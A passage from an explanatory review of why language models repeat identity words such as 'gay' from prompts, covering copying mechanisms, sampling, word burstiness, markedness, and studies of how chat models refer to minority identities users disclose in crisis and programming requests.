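The selected heads are probably not the only ones involved. Five repeat searches on capital cities selected 60 to 96 heads each, and any two searches shared only 32 to 55 per cent of their combined heads. Removing any one of several overlapping sets seems to be enough to suppress the effect.

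### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu extended the test from single words to sentences and to 26 models. They placed a statement before a question and measured how much more likely the model became to repeat the statement as its response. Across six models answering factual questions, the log-probability rose by an average of 2.02 per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. At that rate, a six-token sentence becomes more than 100,000 times as likely. Much of this increase is probably due to induction, because once the model has copied the first word, each later word follows the same word as it did in the prompt.

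They also found that 2 to 4 per cent of the heads in each model matter across different kinds of fact. Switching these heads off cut the average rise from 2.02 to 1.11, whereas switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

Copying lowered average accuracy from 74.1 per cent to 55.9 per cent after a true statement about something else, and to 46.5 per cent after a false statement about the subject of the question. Models further trained to follow instructions lost less accuracy. After a true statement, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 34.7 points and the instruction-tuned version lost 6.2. Both versions gave the copied sentence a similarly large boost in log-probability (2.11 for the base version and 2.14 for the tuned one), but the boost changed the tuned model's answer less often.

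How model size affects copying depends on the text being copied. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured the change in a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost to a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97, while the boost shrank from 9.69 to 2.30 for a word from a false statement and from 7.06 to 3.90 for a word from a true, related statement.

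They fitted these changes with a power law, E(N) = a × Nᵇ, where E is the boost and N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was 0.22 for random words and −0.33 for false statements. Making a model ten times as large therefore multiplies the boost by about 1.6 for a random word and by a little under half for a word from a false statement. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at discounting statements that conflict with what they have learned.

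An identity word in an ordinary sentence is probably most like the related case, where the boost is smaller in larger models but still substantial. The GPT-2 model that Gehman and colleagues used is about the size of the smallest of these models, so it may be more likely than larger base models to repeat words from the prompt.

Liu and Chu's results partly agree. In the Qwen3 family, an opinion statement copied from the prompt gained 3.91 per token in the smallest model and 3.35 in the largest, but opinion statements that were not in the prompt gained more in larger models. Liu and Chu think that smaller models rely more on copying words, while larger ones pick up more of the topic or style. The two studies conflict on false statements, where Liu and Chu found slightly more copying in larger models. Liu and Chu used different models and scored whole sentences instead of single words, and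 it isn't clear which difference matters. Neither study includes the strongest commercial models.

### Where the word returns, and how often it has appeared

Repeating a word more often in a prompt doesn't always make a model more likely to produce it. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put between 1 and 30 copies of a noun in a prompt and measured the probability that the model would produce the noun again. Directly after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around 20 in the three models tested this way. When the copies were followed by the start of a new sentence, "The word I keep thinking about is", the probability usually rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was 22.3 per cent after 3 copies and 6.5 per cent after 30.

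Wang reports a decline in all 13 models, but the measure compares each noun's highest probability with its probability at 30 copies, so it can never be negative. The average curves are a fairer test, and 12 of the 13 began to fall before 30 copies. The decline also depends on the wording, since with four other openings the average for Qwen2.5-7B was highest at 30 copies.

For most prompts, the first few copies matter more than the later decline, because a web sentence rarely contains "gay" more than once or twice. A long conversation about someone's sexuality could include the word thirty times, but across many sentences, whereas Wang tested unbroken blocks of one word.

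Words related in meaning to a noun can also make it more likely to appear, though much less than copies of the noun itself. One of Wang's controls replaced thirty copies of the missing noun with thirty related words. The noun then had a probability of 1.2 to 3.1 per cent in the four models tested, compared with 4 to 26 per cent after the thirty copies and 0.1 per cent or less with neither.

### From probabilities to printed text

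Whether a more probable word appears depends on how the program picks tokens. In an invented example, the probability of "gay" at some position is 0.01 per cent when the prompt doesn't contain the word and 0.5 per cent when it does. A program that always takes the most probable token won't print "gay" in either case. A program that samples from all tokens according to their probabilities will print it at that position fifty times as often, on average, when the word is in the prompt.

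Nucleus sampling, which Gehman and colleagues used with a cutoff of 90 per cent, can exaggerate the difference. The token at 0.01 per cent almost certainly falls in the excluded tail, while the token at 0.5 per cent may stay in. If it does, its probability rises to about 0.56 per cent because the program rescales the remaining probabilities. The prompt can therefore make a word possible at a position where sampling would otherwise have excluded it.

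Temperature also affects repetition. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two words' probabilities, so a word 40 times less likely than the leading candidate becomes 1,600 times less likely. A low temperature therefore makes repetition less likely when the prompt raises a word's probability only slightly, but more likely when the repeated word has become the leading candidate.

Always choosing the most likely token also makes loops common. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the model Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. When the model always chose the most likely token, 82 per cent of the continuations ended up repeating the same sequence. They then tried nucleus sampling on prompts that had led to loops. With cutoffs below 50 per cent, nearly all the output still contained repetition, though often of different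 words. Higher cutoffs reduced repetition more, but much less if the prompt already contained the repeated sequence several times.

Their comparison of attention heads suggests that loops can have more than one cause. Many heads each contributed a little when a loop arose from ordinary text, but a few heads accounted for most of the repetition when the prompt already contained the sequence twice. Identity words from a prompt may also reappear for more than one reason.

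A repetition penalty makes repetition less likely by lowering the score of tokens that have already appeared. Some programs include the prompt's tokens in the penalty, while others include only the generated text. If the prompt is included, the penalty directly reduces carry-over, and a strong one could push an identity word below its usual rate. Carry-over figures from studies with different settings are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model. Mahaut and Franzon mention penalties as a common remedy but tested only nucleus sampling.

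### One identity word, step by step

Take the prompt "My neighbour is a gay man who runs a bakery. He is", and again treat the percentages as invented.

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. Because "gay" is in the context, entrainment raises it, say from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent. It is still unlikely, and nucleus sampling may exclude it. The program draws "a".
2. The text now ends in "is a", and in the prompt "is a" came just before "gay". Induction heads add their push to the entrainment, and "gay" reaches 2 per cent. Words such as "good" and "regular" remain more likely, so in most runs the program draws something else.
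3. Each later phrase about the neighbour offers another chance. Most positions offer almost none, because "gay" would be ungrammatical there.
4. If the program does draw "gay", the word "man" becomes very likely, since it followed "gay" in the prompt. The context now contains "gay" twice, which will usually make a third occurrence more likely still.

Each step is a reasonable guess from experiments on other kinds of words. Niu and colleagues left out the implicit-bias category in the collection of facts they used because they thought it had little to do with distraction. Liu and Chu applied the same filter. One of their opinion prompts mentions immigrants as neighbours, but they did not compare groups. Wang chose nouns to balance frequency and concreteness. A direct test would be easy because any of these designs would work with "gay" and "straight" in place of "Ottawa" and "Promotion".

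### Why copying alone doesn't favour a group

If "straight" replaces "gay" in the prompt about the neighbour, all four steps stay the same. Copying therefore explains why both words reappear, but not why one would reappear more often than the other.

If appearing in the prompt multiplied every word's probability by the same factor, common words would gain the most extra mentions. A tenfold boost would raise one word from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent and a word ten times as common from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a gain ten times as large. "Man" would then gain more than "gay", and its correlation between prompt and continuation would also tend to be higher, the opposite of the pattern reported for GPT-2. If minority words really do reappear more, the boost must differ from word to word. The difference could come from how often each word occurs in the training text and how closely its occurrences cluster there,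 or, in chat models, from later training on how to respond to users.

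## Why minority words may be repeated more than majority words

Copying works the same way for every word, so if minority words are repeated more often, the reason must be the words themselves or how researchers count them. There are four possible explanations, and each could be partly true: minority words are rarer, writers tend to name a group only when it differs from an assumed default, some majority words have other common meanings, and models associate some groups with a narrow range of topics. Rarity is the easiest to work out, and it explains less than one might expect.

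### Words that come in bursts

A word that has appeared once in a text is far more likely to appear again than its overall frequency suggests. Linguists call this burstiness. Church measured it in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000) by splitting each Associated Press story from 1990 into two halves. The word "hostages" appeared in the first half of 1,143 stories, and 638 of these (56 per cent) also had it in the second half. Of the other 77,344 stories, only 557 (0.7 per cent) had it in the second half.

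Suppose a word has probability p of appearing in a document at least once. If mentions were independent of each other, the probability of two would be p². For "Noriega", the name of Panama's recently deposed ruler, p was about 0.006, and the probability of two mentions was about 0.75p. As a rule of thumb, Church puts the probability of two mentions closer to p/2 than to p². Dividing p/2 by p² gives 1/(2p), so the excess over the independent rate is larger for rarer words:

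| | Rarer word | More common word |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mention (p) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Two mentions if independent (p²) | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| Two mentions under the rule (p/2) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Multiple of the independent rate | 250 | 25 |
| Second mention, given a first | about 50% | about 50% |

Under the rule, the ratios therefore differ tenfold while the conditional rates are equal. A study will find a stronger effect for rare words, which include many minority words, if it reports how many times more likely than usual a word becomes, but no difference if it reports how often the word reappears.

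The rule doesn't produce GPT-2's correlations of 0.13 and 0.08 either. If a word is equally common in prompts and continuations, phi equals the carry-over, a − b. Under the rule, a is 1/2, and b must be p/(2(1 − p)) to keep the word's overall rate at p. Phi is then 0.499 for the rarer word and 0.490 for the more common one. For the gap to be as large as GPT-2's, either base rates must differ between prompts and continuations, or one word must recur more readily than the other.

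Words do differ in this way. Church found that the chance of a second mention depends strongly on the kind of word and hardly at all on its frequency. These are some of the rates for 1990:

| Word | In the second half, if absent from the first | In the second half, if present in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.3% | 71% |
| hostages | 0.7% | 56% |
| Kennedy | 0.9% | 27% |
| John | 5.9% | 18% |
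| except | 1.6% | 4.9% |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common overall, but once a text has used the word, "Kennedy" is more than five times as likely to appear again. A story that mentions Noriega is usually about him, while "John" appears in stories on any subject. "Gay" may be repeated more often, like "Kennedy", and "man" less often, like "John". This is a guess, since the published examples include no identity words, but anyone with a large collection of web text could check it.

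Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, also found large differences between equally common words. They studied 2,128 words in an online discussion group about evolution and measured the distance τ, in words, from one use of a word to the next. They then fitted the formula

F(τ) = exp(−a·τ^β)

where F(τ) is the share of distances longer than τ and a is a constant set by the word's frequency. If β is 1, the uses are scattered at random, and lower values mean tighter clusters. "Theory" and "also" each occur about once in 820 words, but β is 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". According to the formula, "theory" is about twice as likely as usual a hundred words after its last use, and "also" is about a quarter more likely.

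A word's type of meaning explained slightly more of the variation in β (32 per cent) than its frequency did (26 per cent). Altmann and colleagues sorted words into four classes, from names such as "Darwin" to logical words such as "hence". "Gay", "white" and "man" would probably all be in the class for properties and relations, along with "blue", so this classification can't explain a difference between them.

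*Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) reports that burstiness is generally more pronounced for rarer words. This is probably consistent with Church's result, though it seems to conflict with it, because the Russian study measures burstiness relative to a word's average frequency, much like the ratios of 250 and 25. It also gives a simple reason for bursts, which is that texts differ in how often they use a word. A single occurrence is therefore evidence about which kind of text one is reading, and a language model can use the same evidence when the prompt contains "gay".

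The linguist Adam Kilgarriff called an extreme case of this burstiness the "whelk" problem, because a text about whelks will have the word in nearly every sentence, however rare it is elsewhere. In *Know thy corpus!*, Sharoff (2020) looked for such bursts in OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data. The most affected words included "trump", "china", "google" and "climate". The published list of 22 words has no identity words, but the ranking favours words that are common as well as bursty, so "gay" could be very bursty and still not make the list.

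### The unnamed default

Markedness began as an idea about grammar. The English plural "cats" is marked, because it has an added "-s", and the singular "cat" is unmarked. According to *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss applied the idea outside grammar in 1963, and Waugh extended it to gender and race in 1982. Waugh noted that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that American texts usually refer to White people without mentioning their race but often mention the race of other people.

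This habit, known as markedness, could make minority words recur for reasons other than rarity. Texts that use the word "gay" are often about being gay, whereas few texts that use "man" are about being a man. If markedness is the cause, a minority word should recur more often than an equally common majority word.

The prediction is less clear for "white" and "straight". Writers usually leave these words out too, and one who specifies "a straight man" often does so because the text is about sexuality. When "straight" describes a person, it may therefore recur as readily as "gay". The main difference would then be that writers rarely use the majority label. "Man" and "woman" are a different case because both are everyday nouns, though writers add "woman" to other nouns, as in "woman doctor", more often than they add "man".

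Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of markedness in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five ethnic groups with three genders and collected 90 self-descriptions, or personas, per combination from each model, 2,700 in all. They treated White people and men as the defaults and looked for words that set the other groups apart:

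1. For each word, they compared its log-odds in a group's personas with its log-odds in the default group's personas. The other texts served as a prior, which keeps chance differences in rare words from looking large.
2. They divided the difference by its standard error to get a z-score and kept words scoring above 1.96.
3. For a combination such as "Asian woman", they kept only words that passed against both White personas and men's personas.

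The words for several non-White groups included "culture", "heritage" and "proud". Those for nonbinary people included "gender", "identity", "norms" and "pronouns". The words for the default groups included "freckles" and "blonde" for White people and "beard" and "jeans" for men. In a smaller set of stories, the only words that distinguished the default groups, apart from direct descriptions of them, were "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and stories about marked groups in general used phrases such as "worked hard".

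These results, from models of 2022 and 2023, suggest that naming a marked group made the text focus more on membership of that group. They provide less evidence about how much the models repeated the group's name. "White" heads the list for White personas and "black" heads the list for Black ones, so the models did use the default group's label when the prompt supplied it. Because every prompt named a group, the study could not show whether the models would leave the default group unnamed on their own.

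### Other meanings and learned topics

"White" and "straight" also have meanings unrelated to identity, which could weaken the measured link between prompt and output for majority words even if the model treats groups the same way. If these other meanings explain the gap between minority and majority words, the gap should shrink or disappear when researchers count only uses that describe people.

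Besides copying a word from the prompt, a model may repeat it because it has learned to associate the group with certain topics. For example, "gay" may make words about marriage law or discrimination more likely, and once the text is about marriage law, "gay" becomes more likely to appear again.

Church found a similar effect in news stories written by people. When a word was missing from the first half of a story, he checked whether it appeared in other stories on similar subjects. In 1991, "peace" appeared in the second half of 50 per cent of stories that had it in the first half, 6.2 per cent of stories that lacked it there but had similar stories containing it, and 0.9 per cent of the rest. The topic alone thus made "peace" nearly seven times as likely, though a mention in the first half had a much larger effect. Wang's experiment with related words, described in the previous section,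 gave the same order of rates for language models.

Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that a group's name changes the rest of the text. They removed pronouns and all explicit references to gender, race and ethnicity from the personas, then trained classifiers to recognize each group from the remaining words. The classifiers were right 96 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 92 per cent for GPT-3.5. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each classifier only separated one group from all the others. When the group is one of fifteen combinations, always answering "another group" would be right 93 per cent of the time. Even strong associations for every group would not make minority words repeat more than majority words. Minority words would have to be tied to narrower topics, or to topics that lead back to the word more often.

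A word's frequency in the training data may affect how much a model relies on such associations. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) proved that, for simplified versions of the networks behind language models trained on artificial tasks, the statistics of the training data govern the competition between using the context and using memorized associations. Common tokens in these tasks have fixed partners to memorize, and rare tokens have none. A model might therefore rely more on copying for a very rare identity word than for "man". But the tokens in the study are abstract symbols, and even "gay" is common enough in web text to have plenty of associations.

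### Characters whose identity the prompt leaves open

If models have learned to leave the default identity unnamed, they should rarely label characters when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Be Generated?* with six recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked for stories and character sketches about people in six jobs and 12 countries or regions, 30 times for each combination. Half of the 51,840 prompts left identity open, and half told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

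The models seldom stated a character's race, religion or orientation unless the prompt asked for it. With open prompts, the typical set of 30 characters from each of the six models had no labels that the researchers could match to a category in official statistics. When the prompt asked for labels, the typical rate was between 80 and 100 per cent, depending on the model and the trait.

Gender was the exception, as nearly every character was labeled with one. This is mostly because English pronouns mark gender, and the program that extracted the labels counted pronouns such as "she" as evidence. A story can therefore make a character's gender obvious without using the word "woman".

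Models often chose a gender other than the traditional default. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a chief executive in the United States, between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women hold 33.0 per cent of such posts and make up 49.8 per cent of the population. In a separate test with nurses, engineers and chief executives in four countries, the share of women ranged from 57 per cent for Qwen3.7-Max to 99 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Only a third of these characters were nurses, so at 99 per cent, nearly all the engineers and chief executives were women too.

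These defaults shift with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked the models to state the character's gender, the share of women fell from 79 to 48 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and rose from 57 to 79 per cent for Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen's figures are less certain because its answers came through two services. In an earlier trial with another model, the share of women was 68 per cent for English prompts and 43 per cent for Chinese ones.

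Zheng and colleagues don't identify the cause. It may be the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, particularly if developers try to counter stereotypes. A chat model's default can be the reverse of the one Waugh described, so the habits of human writers don't reliably predict which word a chat model will mention.

### Unnamed groups and absent groups

The counts of "straight" and "gay" in a set of stories can both be near zero for opposite reasons. Straight characters may be very common without anyone calling them straight, while gay characters may hardly appear. Researchers have to use other clues, such as names, pronouns and partners, to tell these cases apart.

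In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) analysed 500,000 stories from five models of 2023, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. Their 100 prompts described characters as "American" but gave no race, gender or orientation. They inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "mother". Fewer than 3 per cent of the love stories were about couples other than a man and a woman, so almost all featured heterosexual couples, whether or not a story called them straight. Characters with nonbinary pronouns made up less than 0.5 per cent in every model except ChatGPT 3.5, where they reached 3.9 per cent in stories about school.

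For race they used first names. A name counted towards each race in proportion to the people who bear it, based mainly on 27 million Florida voter records:

share of race r for a name = (people with the name who report race r) / (all people with the name)

The name "Sarah" counts as 74.9 per cent White and "John" as 88.0 per cent. By this method, 71.0 to 84.1 per cent of characters were White when the prompt gave nobody more power than anyone else. The method can hide how uniform the characters were, because the White share would be between 75 and 88 per cent even if every character were called Sarah or John.

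Minority names became much more common when the prompt included a character in need of help. In stories about school, "Maria" appeared 550 times under neutral prompts. When the prompt paired a star student with a struggling one, Maria was the star 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times. "Sarah" was the star 10,925 times and the struggling student 5,939 times. The prompt never mentioned race, so the role alone led to the name. This is a learned association from topic to group, and a count of words such as "Latina" would have missed most of it.

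Language models also have a default age for characters when the prompt gives none. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 on everyday topics such as online banking. When the prompt gave no age, the main characters were mostly younger adults, and middle-aged people were largely missing. When the prompt specified an older adult, the stories often treated the character's achievements as remarkable for their age. The prompts asked for a story "for an older adult", which could also describe the intended reader, so this ambiguity may explain some of the difference between the old and young versions.

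Words for unnamed groups and words for absent groups both have a low baseline, b, so a mention in the prompt can multiply the rate of either many times. But the two kinds of word give the model different amounts of information. "Straight" describes a character the model would probably have written anyway, while "gay" changes who the character is and may affect the partner, the family and the plot. If this difference drives repetition, "gay" should be repeated more often than "straight" even when both words have the same baseline.

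### Nurses, pilots and invented peoples

The most useful experiment would keep the words the same and change which group is the default. "Male" and "female" would work well because both usually describe sex and neither is rare. Researchers could sample continuations of "The male nurse said" and "The female nurse said", with "The nurse said" as the baseline, and do the same for "pilot". If markedness drives repetition, models should repeat "male" more than "female" for nurses, and "female" more than "male" for pilots. If rarity drives it, the rarer word should have the larger ratio to the baseline for both jobs.

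This test can't fully separate markedness from learned topics, because the training text probably contains articles about men in nursing and women in aviation. Using invented groups would remove that problem. A researcher could write prompts about a town where nine in ten people are Torans and the rest are Velians, each continuing with a sentence about a Toran or Velian baker. Swapping the two names in half of the prompts and mentioning each equally often would keep the names' spelling and repetition from favouring one group.

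| Explanation | Nurses and pilots | Invented groups | Real words of equal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Same word ahead in both jobs, in ratios | No gap | No gap |
| Unnamed default | The leading word changes with the job | Minority name returns more | Minority word returns more |
| Other meanings | Little or no gap | No gap | Gap only where a word is ambiguous |
| Learned topics | Depends on the topics tied to each phrase | No gap | Gap mainly in continuations on those topics |

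A gap for the invented groups would show that a model can treat a minority as more worth naming without having learned anything about that group, but not how much this contributes to the gap for "gay". To test that, one could block the model from producing topic words such as "marriage" and "rights" and see whether it still repeats "gay" more often than an equally common majority word.

Each test should use both the base and the chat version of the same model. Adding "chief executive" to the list of jobs would be especially informative. In web text, "female chief executive" is probably the marked phrase, so a base model should repeat "female" more. If a chat model makes nearly every chief executive it invents a woman, it might repeat "male" more instead.

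## How chat models refer to identities that users disclose

Chat models are roughly ten times as likely to refer to a minority identity that a user discloses as to a majority one. Goel and colleagues tested six models and found such references in 17 to 26 per cent of replies for minority identities, compared with about 2 per cent for majority identities. Copying from the prompt can explain little of this gap, because the minority and majority words appeared in the same position. The models seem to treat a user's identity as relevant to their problem only when it is a minority identity. This can be useful, as when a reply recommends a crisis line for young gay people, but it can also lead a model to invent a cause for the user's distress.

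### The same post with sixteen openings

The posts came from two collections. Goel and colleagues took 654 from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support each other, and 500 from SH-Detection, a set of social media posts about self-harm. They gave each post to the models in 16 versions:

- Nine opened with a minority identity: gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant.
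- Four opened with a majority identity: straight, cisgender (not trans), White or Christian.
- Three were the controls mentioned earlier: a student, a teacher and the unchanged post.

The prompts are closely matched in wording. For example, "I'm gay." and "I'm straight." differ by one word. One small problem was that some replies to "I'm Christian." treated "Christian" as the writer's name.

The six models were Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. They were told to be helpful and empathetic, and they always generated the most probable next token. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then judged how each reply treated the identity, even if the reply didn't name it. For example, a reply can recommend the Trevor Project, a US crisis service for young LGBTQ+ people, without using the word "gay".

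| How the reply refers to the identity | Reddit posts | SH-Detection posts |
|---|---|---|
| Support service for the group | 9.8% | 14.4% |
| Identity presented as a cause of the distress | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Other mention | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| **Any reference, minority identities** | 16.9% | 25.5% |
| **Any reference, majority identities** | 2.0% | 2.2% |

More than half of the references to minority identities recommend support services. There are almost no crisis lines specifically for straight or White people, so the models had no equivalent to recommend to the majority groups. When these recommendations are excluded, references to minority identities fall to about 7 and 11 per cent, still at least three times the figure for majority identities.

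The figures for attributed distress depend on how well GPT-5-nano judged the replies. One of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with its judgement on 24 of the 25 it had flagged and all 25 it had not. This is good evidence that the flagged cases are real, but weak evidence that the judge missed few. If it had missed a real attribution in one of every twenty unflagged replies, a sample of 25 would contain none of them more than a quarter of the time. The true rate could be well above 1.9 per cent. Very low rates mean little, because the judge also flagged 0.6 per cent of replies to the Reddit posts with no added sentence, more than for any majority identity.

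### Helplines for some groups, explanations for others

The average over nine minority identities hides large differences. These are the rates for all six models together:

| Disclosed identity | Distress attributed to it (Reddit / SH-Detection) | Support service for the group (Reddit / SH-Detection) |
|---|---|---|
| Trans | 3.5% / 5.7% | 19.0% / 27.5% |
| Gay | 1.6% / 3.1% | 18.9% / 26.6% |
| Lesbian | 1.2% / 1.7% | 18.2% / 27.2% |
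| Bisexual | 0.9% / 2.0% | 15.1% / 20.6% |
| Muslim | 0.3% / 0.4% | 8.7% / 15.5% |
| Black | 2.1% / 3.0% | 8.3% / 11.6% |
| Immigrant | 5.1% / 11.4% | 0.8% / 2.9% |
| Disabled | 1.4% / 3.3% | 0.7% / 1.8% |
| Latino | 1.0% / 1.6% | 0.7% / 1.7% |
| Each majority identity | 0.3% or less | 0.7% or less |

Immigrants were the most likely to be told that their identity caused their distress, and among the least likely to get the name of an organization that might help. The pattern for Muslims was almost the opposite. The four LGBTQ+ identities accounted for at least three quarters of all recommended services, so a list with fewer LGBTQ+ identities would have produced a smaller overall gap.

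The models also differed widely. Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to being an immigrant in 14 per cent of replies to the Reddit posts and 34 per cent of replies to the SH-Detection posts. For Qwen3.5-9B the figures were 11 and 20 per cent. For the Reddit posts, GPT-4o-mini's figure was 1.4 per cent and Phi-4-mini's was 0.5 per cent. Across all nine minority identities, Gemini and Qwen produced about four fifths of the attributions in replies to the Reddit posts. These two are among the more recent of the six models, so such attributions don't seem to be disappearing, although six models are too few to show a trend.

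In one example, the writer of a post wanted to die, had called crisis lines and was worried about their husband's reaction. Nothing in the post linked this distress to the writer's sexuality. When the post began with "I'm straight.", the model wrote about "a heavy burden of shame about your emotions". When it began with "I'm bisexual.", the model wrote about "shame about your bisexuality" in an otherwise almost identical sentence.

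The models attributed distress to the writer's identity more often when the writer was in less danger. In another 153 Reddit posts, which were about loneliness and had no suicidal content, the models attributed the distress to a minority identity in 5.8 per cent of replies and to a majority identity in 0.3 per cent. For immigrants the rate was 14.3 per cent. A likely reason for the difference from suicidal posts is that replies to those posts consist largely of safety advice, which leaves less room for explanations.

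The disclosed identity made little difference to the safety advice. Within each model, the share of replies that recognized the risk of suicide or gave a crisis number differed by less than 2 percentage points between minority and majority identities. An audit that checked only for refusals and crisis numbers would have found that the models treated the two groups almost equally.

### ChatGPT and fifty counselling questions

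*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap for ChatGPT 5.3. The researchers drew 50 questions at random from Counsel Chat, a public collection of questions people have sent to therapists. The questions were about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups. Each had an original version, one in which the writer said they were straight, and one in which the writer said they were gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. In March 2026 the researchers entered every version into the ChatGPT app three times, each time in a new chat, and collected 450 replies.

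ChatGPT acknowledged the identity in 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ cases and in 2 of the 50 straight cases. In 9 of the LGBTQIA+ cases and none of the straight ones, the researchers judged that a reply emphasized the identity when it wasn't relevant to the question.

Each of the 39 cases counted because at least one of its three replies acknowledged the identity, so the share of single replies that did so could be lower than 78 per cent. It would be 26 per cent (39 of 150) if only one reply did so in each of these cases, and about 40 per cent if the three replies were independent of each other. For the straight cases, the share must lie between 1.3 and 4 per cent. The gap for single replies could therefore be as small as 26 against 4 per cent, which is still wide. At that end of the range, ChatGPT would be close to the models that Goel and colleagues tested.

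The wording of the disclosures wasn't matched either. In the example Callihoo and colleagues print, one version begins "I am a lesbian" and the other "I identify as straight". Few straight people would put it that way, and it's hard to say whether the phrase makes a model more or less likely to respond to the disclosure. Goel and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with matched sentences, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

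In one prompt, a woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop and whether her medication could be causing them. ChatGPT answered the version that didn't disclose her sexuality as if she had said she was bisexual, and explained that being bisexual doesn't need to "stop". Callihoo and colleagues treat this as an error by the model, but it might also come from the app's memory feature, which can carry details from one chat to another, or from a mistake in copying replies into the spreadsheet. They used the app's default settings and don't mention whether memory was off. If details did carry over between chats, they could have affected other cases too.

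The replies acknowledged users' identities in different ways. A straight person who asked about the winter blues was told that "being straight doesn't affect the strategies". A gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh was told that many gay men have "a habit of using humor as a social shield". A lesbian who wrote about loneliness and a recent hospital stay was told that nothing about her identity was a problem, though she hadn't suggested that it was. The practical advice was mostly similar across the three versions. One exception was a lesbian mother's question about how to help her severely depressed daughter. All three replies comforted the mother and offered practical strategies only if she asked again, whereas the original version of the question got a direct answer.

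### Nationality and gender in programming help

The models in these two studies were talking to people in distress, whose background may well matter, but a programmer's background has no bearing on how a sorting algorithm should work. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, 1,055 programming problems along with a description of the developer they were assisting. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (woman, man and non-binary) and two levels of experience. A neutral version of the prompt had no description.

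Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, so Gupta and colleagues could count references to the user in each part separately:

| Reference to the user's background | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning → answer | GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning → answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 30.2% → 8.6% | 70.1% → 16.7% |
| Gender | 12.3% → 9.5% | 31.1% → 0.9% |
| Experience | 41.1% → 24.9% | 31.0% → 0.1% |
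| Text in the user's language | 9.9% → 32.5% | 1.4% → 25.3% |
| Greeting such as "Hola" or "Namaste" | 19.2% → 65.4% | almost none |

The models often noted the user's nationality or gender while working on the problem and then left it out of the answer. Instead, they added a greeting or some text in Portuguese, Spanish or another language. A count of words such as "Brazilian" would not detect this, although the reply clearly depends on where the user comes from.

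These rates are probably higher than a programmer would see in practice. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of wording the description and kept the one that produced the most references, because they wanted a measurable effect. Another wording, which gave the same information in a plain line of context before the task, produced few references.

The published figures only partly show whether the models named some groups more than others, because the breakdown by group combines all five kinds of reference. Gemini's answers contained an average of 1.79 kinds of reference for men and 1.77 for women. Most programmers are men, so a model that mentioned gender only when it differed from the default should have mentioned it more often for women. The averages are nearly equal, but greetings and foreign-language text make up so much of them that they could hide a difference in gender words.

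Non-binary users received only 0.89 references, about half as many as men and women. This is the opposite of the pattern in replies to people in distress, where minority identities drew more references. Gemini may have been more cautious with this identity. Grammar may also contribute, since Spanish and Portuguese usually require a masculine or feminine form for a word like "developer", while English does not.

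By nationality, Gemini's answers averaged 1.77 kinds of reference for Brazilians, 1.59 for Spaniards and 1.10 for Indians. GPT-OSS-120B's averaged far fewer, with 0.71 for Spaniards, 0.41 for Brazilians and 0.23 for Indians. Indians had the lowest average in both models, probably because of language. Portuguese is the obvious choice for a Brazilian and Spanish for a Spaniard, but India has many languages and its programmers commonly work in English. None of the users was American or British, so the experiment can't show whether the models mention foreign nationalities more often than one they might treat as the default.

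### Relevance more than copying

The asymmetry in chat models is in the same direction as GPT-2's correlations of 0.13 and 0.08, but it probably has a different cause. If the models were mainly copying, "I'm White." and "I'm Black." should have had similar effects, since each puts one common word in the same position. Copying also tends to raise a word's probability only slightly, which would rarely have changed the text because Goel and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token every time.

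Moreover, replies often don't repeat the exact identity word from the prompt. "Immigrant" became "your immigration status" and "bisexual" became "your bisexuality". One reply to "I'm trans." mentioned "gender dysphoria", and a reply can recommend the Trevor Project without using any identity word. A mechanism that raises the probability of tokens already in the context can't produce these responses by itself, because the model has to connect the identity with the situation.

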